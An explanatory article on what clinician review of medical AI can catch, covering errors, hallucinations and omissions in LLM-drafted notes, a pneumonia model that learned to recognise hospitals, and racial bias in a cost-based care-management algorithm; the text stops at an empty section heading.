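# What human review of medical AI is meant to catch: errors, bias, poor fit for the patient and unkindness

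## What clinical algorithms do and why a clinician is asked to check them

A clinical algorithm is any rule, statistical model or AI system whose output informs the care, insurance coverage or information a patient gets. The output may be a score, label, recommendation or text. Hospitals, insurers and lawmakers worry that some outputs will do harm, and they usually respond with human review, also called "human in the loop". A reviewer, usually a clinician, checks the output before it takes effect and can change or reject it.

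People who call for review expect the clinician to catch wrong answers and to notice when an algorithm works less well for some groups of patients than for others, when its output doesn't suit the individual patient, and when the output is unkind. It is far from obvious that one person looking at one output can do all of that.

### Three sorts of clinical algorithm

Risk scores have been around for decades. A prediction model calculates a probability from facts already in a patient's electronic record, such as pulse, temperature and blood results. A typical one estimates the chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill. If the probability passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. In 2024 about seven in ten American hospitals reported having predictive AI built into their record systems, and more than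 nine in ten of those used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 59% had it, compared with 96% of the largest hospitals.

An AI image reader might mark a shadow on a chest X-ray that could be a tumor, and a radiologist then looks at the marked spot along with the rest of the film. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% use it to point out features on a scan, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In 81% of UK cancer centers, AI outlines the tumor and the nearby organs before radiotherapy, and an oncologist checks the lines. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research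 Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

The newest type of clinical algorithm is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. Some LLM tools, called "ambient scribes", record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the visit note, which the doctor is supposed to read and correct. Others draft discharge instructions or replies to messages patients send through an online portal.

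*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals using record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had a scribe or was still installing one, so the figure is a poor guide to how many doctors use one. In a study by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (2026), 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions had taken up a scribe. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The share using it to draft portal replies was 19%, up from 9% in 2024.

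The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI. So when an LLM drafts a note, the clinician who signs it is often the first person outside the developer and the hospital to judge whether the text is any good.

All three tools change the clinician's work in much the same way. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer. Instead of writing the message or making the diagnosis from scratch, the doctor now accepts, rejects or revises the software's output, and so becomes the "final filter".

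### Calibration, false negatives and false positives

A prediction model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. The table uses invented numbers to show a calibrated sepsis score applied to 1,000 patients.

| Risk the model gives | Patients | Develop sepsis | Do not develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
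| 5% | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

In each row, the share of patients who develop sepsis matches the score (40 of 800 is 5%, and so on). But a hospital can't act on calibration alone. It also has to pick a threshold for the alert. Suppose it picks 20%. The software then flags the 200 patients in the bottom two rows of the table, and 60 of them develop sepsis. The other 140 are false positives, patients without the disease whom the algorithm flags. The 40 patients who develop sepsis despite a score of 5% are false negatives, sick patients whom the algorithm misses.

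If the nurses complain about too many alarms and the hospital raises the threshold to 60%, the same model produces 20 false positives instead of 140, but 70 false negatives instead of 40.

In the top row, 40 of the 800 people with a score of 5% got sepsis, so 5% was the right figure for the group. But those 40 had the same score as the 760 who stayed well, so a reviewer needs other evidence, from the bedside or the chart, to tell them apart.

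### What it means to review an output

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explained human review to Michigan Law using the example of a skin lesion. In the first case, a patient photographs a mark on their arm, an AI system classifies it as precancerous, and nobody reviews the result. In the second, the system flags the lesion as potentially precancerous and a dermatologist looks at it and confirms the finding, so the decision has a human in the loop.

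*Humans in the Loop*, which Price wrote with two fellow law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), formally defines a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This is broader than human review, since a doctor who merely chooses whether to open a diagnostic tool would count. The definition also deliberately doesn't require the person to be effective, so a dermatologist who clicked "confirm" on every lesion without looking would still be in the loop. Crootof and colleagues chose this loose definition because, in their view, the law regularly puts people into automated decisions without making sure that they can do what they are there to do.

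When a dermatologist checks every output, she sees the lesion before anyone acts on the software's reading. In an audit, the hospital lets the readings take effect and later compares a sample of, say, 500 with the biopsy results and counts the misses. The audit may come too late for the patients in the sample, but the hospital needs results from many patients to tell whether a score is calibrated or how often an image reader misses a cancer. About four in five American hospitals with predictive AI said in 2024 that they did some evaluation or monitoring after installing it. Price wants monitoring too, covering the clinician and the software as a pair over time.

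### Price's list and the nine roles

Price told Michigan Law that the algorithm may not be right for a particular patient, it may be biased, it may have errors, or "maybe it's not kind". Price said a frequent solution to any of these problems is to put a human in the loop, which is the dermatologist's role here.

The list is casual and combines failures that require quite different work from the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues are more careful in the 2023 article, which sets out nine roles that a lawmaker might want a human in the loop to play. They offer these as examples, and one person can fill several roles at once.

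The most familiar role is corrective, and it comes in three varieties. The first is error correction, in which a human fixes an algorithm's factually wrong answer. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside medicine. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud, and for a time it charged people and began seizing their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The lower rate suggests that review helped, but reviewers still let many wrong findings through. The two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added. Crootof and colleagues also warn that improving "accuracy" involves choosing which errors to reduce. An algorithm that catches more cancers in photographs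 of skin will typically flag more harmless lesions too, the same trade-off as in the sepsis table.

Situational correction deals with an answer that is generally right but wrong in a particular case. For example, an algorithm might estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if needed. That is reasonable for most patients, but the estimate doesn't hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions on religious grounds, or in a clinic with no blood to give. A physician who knows this would ideally adjust the figure or change the plan. The same article cautions that every patient is different in some respect, and a reviewer who tailors everything loses the benefit of treating like cases alike.

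Bias correction is the third variety. An algorithm's conclusion may be statistically accurate, given the data behind it, and still reflect a systemic bias that society rejects. It may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Facial recognition has had a higher error rate for Black women than for White men, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that this may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado required a person to verify its matches. How much that person helps depends on whether the human or the algorithm is more biased, which varies by field.

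Three of Price's worries match the three kinds of correction. Error correction addresses errors, bias correction addresses bias, and situational correction addresses poor fit, where an output is right for most patients like this one but wrong for this one. Unkindness matches none of these and is closest to the dignitary role, in which the human is there to protect the dignity of the person affected by the decision.

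The dignitary role rests on the idea that using a machine to decide something important about a person treats that person as an object, a bundle of data. In the strong form of the argument, the mere presence of a human cures this, because being dealt with by a fellow human is itself a mark of respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom the article cites, has called this view "neo-Luddite". The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find perhaps more palatable, depends on what the human does. A person can make the decision less objectifying by listening to context that the algorithm left out, or by giving the patient a way to contest the decision.

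Neither form of the dignitary argument is quite about kindness. A message that blames a patient for their weight satisfies the strong form if a doctor personally approved it, while a considerate message that no human has seen violates it. Part of what Price has in mind probably belongs under another of the nine roles, the interface role, where a human stands between the system and the patient. The article's example is a physician who delivers grave news that came entirely from an algorithm. Such a physician may have had no power over the decision. Price told Michigan Law that explaining results with empathy and double-checking their accuracy are different jobs, and that whoever puts a human in the loop should identify which one they expect.

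The remaining roles are to step in when the system breaks down (resilience), to give reasons for a decision (justificatory), to take the blame (accountability), to show that somebody has done something (stand-in), to slow things down (friction) and to keep a person in a job ("warm body"). They matter here mainly because they require so little of the person, or such different things. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how the algorithm reached it but no power to alter it, and someone who is there to take on the liability may only need to be present.

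### The argument for review

Crootof and colleagues think it is wrong to expect a machine with a person added to have the strengths of both, because the combination has problems of its own, such as botched handoffs and the difficulty of staying alert while a machine does most of the work. The case for using review to correct errors rests on that expectation, which assumes that machines are good at repetitive work and people are good at context. Crootof and colleagues call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". AHRQ likewise cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

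Whether the picture is wrong in medicine depends on the failure and on the reviewer, and it helps to spell out what would have to be true. For human review to protect patients against a given failure, four premises must hold:

1. The failure can be seen in the case at hand.
2. The reviewer knows enough to see it.
3. The reviewer acts on it.
4. The change makes the decision better.

The first premise seems sound when the system labels an ordinary freckle precancerous, because the freckle is visible in the photograph. It seems much weaker when the system misses one cancer in ten, because no single photograph shows that rate. The second premise depends on which doctor is checking. A dermatologist may recognize a freckle that a family doctor would not, but the family doctor may know things about the patient that the dermatologist doesn't. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025)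 notes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to the individual provider in the room, who "presumably" knows the patient and the setting, and argues that providers are poorly prepared for this burden.

A reviewer can also see the problem and let it pass, either for lack of time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount the evidence against it. The third premise then fails. The fourth fails when a reviewer's decision to depart from the output (an override) is a mistake. For example, the dermatologist may dismiss a correct reading.

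Review corrects a failure only if all four premises hold, which is less likely than it feels even when each premise is fairly likely. Suppose each holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, which sounds like a competent reviewer in a decent hospital. Review would then correct 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the algorithm's failures. The harm done when the reviewer overrode correct outputs would reduce that gain.

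## Errors: outputs that are false, invented or incomplete

An error is an output that is false, invented or dangerously incomplete by ordinary medical standards. Of the four failures, errors seem the easiest for a clinician to catch, because there is usually a right answer and the clinician has spent years learning how to find it. How reliably clinicians catch an error depends heavily on the form it takes.

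Suppose a six-year-old with a penicillin allergy comes to an emergency department with an ear infection, and an LLM drafts her discharge note. The draft might recommend amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and falsely state that it is safe for her. It might include a normal lung examination that nobody carried out (a fabrication) or leave out the allergy (an omission). The LLM might also misread the record and list her father's asthma as hers.

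These kinds of error overlap, since a misreading usually ends up as a false statement on the page, but the reviewer has to catch them in different ways. The doctor can catch the amoxicillin error with medical knowledge alone. To catch the asthma error, she has to check the record or remember what the father told her. To catch the missing allergy, she has to think of allergies when the page doesn't mention them.

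Researchers call fabrications "hallucinations", and many also use the word for misreadings, so hallucination rates from two studies can measure different kinds of error.

Prediction models and image readers produce false negatives and false positives. A model can also do well at the hospital that supplied its training data but worse at a new site.

### A pneumonia model that learned to recognize the hospital

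Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked out how this can happen. They trained a neural network, a type of model that learns patterns from labeled examples, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested it on X-rays not used in training, some from the same two hospitals and some from a hospital network in Indiana.

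The model's AUC ("area under the curve") was 0.931 on new X-rays from its two home hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher risk than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop meant many more false alarms in Indiana, where the model had to flag 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia to catch at least 95% of the pneumonias, compared with 29% at its home hospitals.

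The problem began with the hospitals' different mixes of patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. When the two collections are combined, about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others come from NIH. A model can therefore rank most pairs correctly by identifying the hospital and giving every Mount Sinai patient the higher risk. Zech and colleagues tested that rule, which ignores the lungs, and it scored 0.861.

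To test whether a network could tell the hospitals apart, the researchers trained another one to do only that. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two home hospitals. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but the network didn't depend on it, since most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

If the pneumonia model was using this shortcut, it should do worse when tested on one hospital's X-rays at a time, because knowing the hospital wouldn't help. Its score did fall, from 0.931 to 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and to 0.733 on NIH's alone.

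Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied how useful the shortcut was. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on patients from the training hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut therefore made the model look better when tested at the hospitals it was trained on, while making it perform worse in Indiana.

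The pooled model scored 0.931 at the two hospitals it was trained on, which greatly overstated how accurate it would be at a new hospital. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, though that was still higher than the score of either single-hospital model there. The models trained on only one hospital lost accuracy at the other. They showed no significant loss in Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, a real loss would have been easy to miss.

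A radiologist who reviews such a model can still look at the lungs and disagree about a particular patient. But nothing on one film shows that the score came from a metal token, or that the model flags far more healthy people here than it did at home. Zech and colleagues themselves found out only late, by going through images by hand, that Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers and that the images looked different. A hospital has a better chance of finding the problem if it tests the model on its own past X-rays before anyone relies on it. (A model can also lose accuracy for one group of patients within a single hospital, which is a matter of bias.)

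### How often LLMs get medical text wrong

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest manual counts of errors, though the model it tested, GPT-4, is now outdated. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The study is known as CREOLA, after its checking software.

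Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. The doctors also found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) had relevant content that the notes had left out. Asgari and colleagues call all 191 unsupported sentences hallucinations, though only 82 were plain fabrications. Another 56 contradicted a clinically relevant fact, and the rest mixed up topics or supplied a cause that nobody had mentioned.

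Both percentages look reassuringly small, partly because of their denominators. Notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the unsupported sentences were spread evenly, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share is likely lower because these sentences probably cluster. The two rates also have different denominators, which makes it hard to see that there were about nine omissions for every hallucination.

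Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were worse than omissions, and individually they were. They rated 44% of hallucinations as "major", meaning that the mistake could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A reviewer who caught every hallucination but no omissions would therefore miss most of the major mistakes.

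The study's authors all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts they tested, so they had an interest in a good result. Clinicians also wrote notes from transcripts for the study, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the LLM's but fewer omissions. An LLM's notes should therefore be compared with clinicians' notes rather than with an error-free note.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) also tested GPT-4 but counted errors per summary instead of per sentence. Of 100 summaries of real emergency visits, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out something clinically relevant. A third had no errors. Most errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

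In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes in June and August 2026. The consultations were recorded encounters, some with actors as patients, and scenarios the team made up. The team calls the products A, B and C and could not get their version numbers. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Some failures were invented names and dates, which a hospital's record system would often have filled in correctly. Excluding these names and dates, the figure is 24.8%.

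Two of the three scribes recorded what a patient described over the telephone as a physical examination. In one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, a clinician took back a treatment, and two products recorded it as care the patient had received.

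Fox and colleagues looked for the failures by having the LLM Claude Opus 5 search every note, which produced 13,678 possible errors. Filtering these for importance left 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and a second LLM, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each one, with a third model to break ties, and 618 remained. A physician on the team checked 21 of those and agreed with 20. An outside clinician checked another 12 and agreed with all 12.

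The result depends heavily on how strict the checking is. For a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues replaced the instruction to refute anything refutable with a lenient one and changed nothing else. The share of possible errors that counted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Across the standards they tried, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. The headline figure of one in three is near the strict end, and it may be low by a doctor's standard, because the team's physician reviewed nine important possible errors that the AI panel had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine failures.

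This partly explains why published hallucination rates vary so widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. Anyone comparing two products by these rates should first check whether the same people counted the same kinds of error.

Hallucination remains common in newer models, on at least one measure. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a 2026 study of medical assessments from GPT-5, o3-mini and the much older GPT-3.5. Hallucination rates ranged from 34% to 37%, so GPT-5's rate was at most slightly lower than GPT-3.5's.

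At Stanford, a system built on reasoning models (LLMs that work through a problem in steps before answering) drafted summaries of hospital stays for 11 doctors over ten weeks. According to epocrates, the researchers concluded in May 2026 that such tools may carry "minimal safety risk". However, the safety outcomes came from the doctors' own reports, which can't include mistakes they didn't notice.

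### Which errors reviewers catch

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of ambient voice technology, cites a study of notes made by speech-recognition software in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors are probably easier to notice in such notes than in LLM output, because a wrongly transcribed word often turns a sentence into nonsense, and LLMs rarely write nonsensical sentences.

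*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil 2026), an October preprint, reports a trial in a pediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff assembled the first kind from standard templates, as usual. An open-weight LLM (one that a hospital can download and run on its own computers) drafted the second kind, and a clinician reviewed the draft before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

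The main outcome was how well families understood the child's condition and care as the record described them. Their understanding was no better afterward, with a difference between the groups of −0.01 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). Comparing the drafts with the signed versions produced a more interesting result for human review.

The LLM added 22 claims that nothing in the chart supported, and the clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the clinicians corrected 6 (27%). Both types of error were in the same documents, reviewed by the same clinicians. With only 22 errors of each type, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 93% for unsupported claims and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

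The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 mistakes still went into the final documents. A hospital that tracked edits would have thought the reviewers were careful. Yesil advises comparing the unedited drafts with the signed records and counting the mistakes reviewers missed.

However, none of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. The 58 AI-assisted records among them are too few to establish how rare serious mistakes are. If 5% of such records had a serious mistake, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

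Other studies found lower rates of detection. In September 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* published a study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, Ashoo reports, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. GPT-4o is an old model, but the study tested the clinicians' ability to spot hallucinations, and a newer model that produces more convincing text is unlikely to make that easier. Experienced doctors might do better.

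Experience did not keep doctors from missing errors in a 2025 simulation in the same journal. The researchers gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages, some with planted factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. In most cases they didn't revise the part that was wrong.

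These detection rates come from different tasks, and it would be a mistake to average them. What the reviewer already knew probably accounts for much of the spread. A clinician who has just examined a child knows that nobody mentioned a rash, so an invented rash clashes with a fresh memory. A junior doctor reading GPT-4o's account of a drug has only general medical knowledge to set against it, and may be hoping to learn something from the text. In terms of the four premises, the mistake is there to be seen in both cases, but the second reader is much less likely to know enough to see it. (Clinicians also sometimes accept advice that they had the knowledge to reject, which is a separate problem.)

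Wrongly expanded abbreviations are also hard to catch because the result looks plausible. "MS" in a chart can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the LLM picks the wrong one, the draft names a real disease, correctly spelled and in a sensible place, and no longer contains the ambiguous letters that might have made a reader pause. The reviewer has to go back to the chart to find the mistake, and nothing in the draft gives her a reason to. Sarah Preum, who worked on a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The drafts in that analysis often missed clinical context.

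An omission leaves no sentence in the note for the reviewer to doubt. *For the record* points out that she has to recognize what is absent instead of correcting what is present. She can do this from memory, by recalling what the patient told her and checking that it is all there, or she can go back to the source. Going by the CREOLA figures, a doctor looking for hallucinations reads the 29 sentences of an average note and asks whether each is true. To look for omissions, she has to read about 110 sentences of transcript and ask whether each one matters and whether it made it into the note. Few doctors will do that much checking, since the note was meant to save them time.

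### Making errors easier to see

One remedy for omissions is to make them visible in the note. Asgari and colleagues instructed GPT-4 always to document whether the patient had drug allergies, and to write "unknown" if the transcript gave no information. A doctor who sees "allergies: unknown" in the note of a child with a penicillin allergy can then correct the entry. Together with other changes to the instructions, this cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In another series of trials, revised instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0.

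One change that sounded sensible led to more major hallucinations. GPT-4 produced 25 when it first extracted a list of facts and then based the note on that list, compared with 4 in the version without the list. A hospital that changes an AI scribe's settings therefore has reason to count the errors again.

Another remedy is to link each statement in the draft to the passage it came from, so that the reviewer can check it without searching. When the doctors counting errors looked at a sentence in the note, the CREOLA software highlighted the closest match in the transcript. It also worked in reverse, which helps reviewers find omissions. A link from the note can't point to a fact the note leaves out, but a doctor who starts from the mother's remark about penicillin in the transcript can see that it has no good match in the note. The study didn't compare doctors with and without the highlighting,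 so it doesn't show how many more errors the links helped them find.

Ashoo divides the checking of an AI answer into three steps: whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the LLM interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A link makes only the first step quick. The second requires a reader who understands the evidence. For the third, a doctor may have to redo most of the reasoning herself, in which case it's unclear what work the AI has saved her.

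A hospital can also have a second AI system check the first. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But high agreement is easy to achieve when most statements are true. In the CREOLA notes, a checker that approved every sentence would have agreed with the doctors 98.5% of the time.

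The AUC doesn't have this flaw. *Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations*, a preprint on a detector called CHECK, reports strong AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98 on text from several models, including GPT-5.

Suppose a good detector catches 90% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones (hypothetical figures), and the notes have CREOLA's error rate. In 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag about 13 and raise about 49 false alarms. Four out of five flags would be wrong, the kind of rate that leads people to ignore alerts. But there would be only about two flags per note, and asking a reviewer to check two sentences properly is far more reasonable than asking them to check all 29.

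The results also depend on which AI checker the hospital picks. When Fox and colleagues used their two AI reviewers separately, with the same strict instruction, one found failures in 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 54.8%. AI checkers also seem to be weak at spotting omissions, as humans are. The same team's companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, addresses this problem.

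Some developers build the checking into the system that produces the output. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, compared single LLMs with a framework in which several AI agents work on the recommendation. Across six LLMs, the framework reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. That still leaves many errors for a doctor to find in an emergency.

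Links and automated checks both compare the output with the record, so they are of little use when the record itself is wrong. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues (2026) tested nine LLMs on real discharge summaries, each with one made-up recommendation inserted. One recommendation advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that the LLMs often repeated the false advice, though larger models tended to do so less. If an output repeated the advice about milk, a link would lead to the same advice in the record, and a checker that only compared the two would approve it. Catching the error takes someone who knows that milk does not treat a bleeding esophagus.

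## Bias: outputs that serve some groups of patients worse

Bias is a systematic difference, without good medical reason, in how well an algorithm serves different groups of patients. Suppose a sepsis score misses 10% of men with sepsis and 15% of women with sepsis. A doctor who spots sepsis in a woman the score missed has caught an error, in this case a false negative. The bias is the gap between the two rates, and nobody can see that gap by looking at a single patient.

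The definition needs the words "without good medical reason" because groups of patients do differ medically. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study in which GPT recommended urgent care more often for older people. That could be bias, or it could be sensible, since the same chest pain is more worrying at 80 than at 20. Advice that changes with a patient's income is much harder to justify medically.

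### Where bias comes from

Sometimes the data leave out people who will later depend on the algorithm. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and they use the grade in deciding whom to offer surgery. The scale dates from the 1960s and was based on a white British population. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses evidence that it suits other people less well. In the US, Black patients and patients with low incomes report more knee pain than others, and the grade explains only a small part of the difference. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays of a more varied group, 20% of them Black, and its predictions explained much more of the difference. They suspect that the grade overlooks some physical causes of pain, but they can't say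 which, because it is hard to tell what features of the knee the network uses.

A model trained on a large and varied dataset can still be biased if the records reflect unequal care. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, quotes Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who gives the example of heart failure in women. If doctors have underdiagnosed it, a model trained on their records could associate being female with a lower risk. Testing the model on more of the same records wouldn't expose the problem, because if both the doctors and the model missed a woman's heart failure, she would be recorded as healthy and the model's answer would be counted as correct.

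The developer can also choose the wrong target, the quantity the model learns to predict. Researchers call this label bias. It arises when the target stands in for what the hospital wants to know but reflects it less accurately for some groups.

Bias can also come from the facts a model uses. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and accidental injury predicted stroke. Neither has much to do with strokes, but both are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may do worse for people who use little. Some formulas include race directly, as older equations for kidney function did. The STONE score, which estimates whether a patient has kidney stones, adds three points if the patient isn't Black. *Positively Aware*, a magazine about HIV, reports that race is now optional on these forms, and warns that the lower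 score could lead a doctor to examine a Black patient less thoroughly.

### When predicted cost stood in for need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms, made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. They used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

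The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to be offered the same help.

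This happened because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less to treat than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured patients can still lack a ride to the clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and planned surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

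The algorithm predicted these costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the predictions against cost would have found hardly any bias, even though, as Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many people this affected. It replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

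They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
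| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, but the differences in those columns are modest. The share of Black patients nearly doubled from one model to another. A developer who compared the models only on overall accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice mattered much.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

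In a statement in Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum publicly called the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It argued that cost was only one of many elements for selecting patients and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. A spokesperson later told Positively Aware that one health system had used a cost predictor incorrectly and that the algorithm itself was not racially biased. New York's regulators did not consider accuracy on cost sufficient and, according to Government Technology, asked UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

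Optum is right that the model did what it was built to do. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) that the predictions of cost were unbiased and the harm came from using cost as a proxy for need. But it's hard to dismiss this as one customer's mistake, because the Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well cost was predicted when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered a single algorithm at one medical center. The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the link between score and illness was peculiar to that center, though it doesn't show how other hospitals used the score.

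In its defense, Optum also relies on human review, expecting doctors' knowledge to make up for what the cost model lacks. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because they knew which patients had entered the program. Of those patients, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score band, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. So the doctors corrected at most a small part of the bias. Eligibility rules also affected enrollment, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgment alone.

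### Rival meanings of "unbiased"

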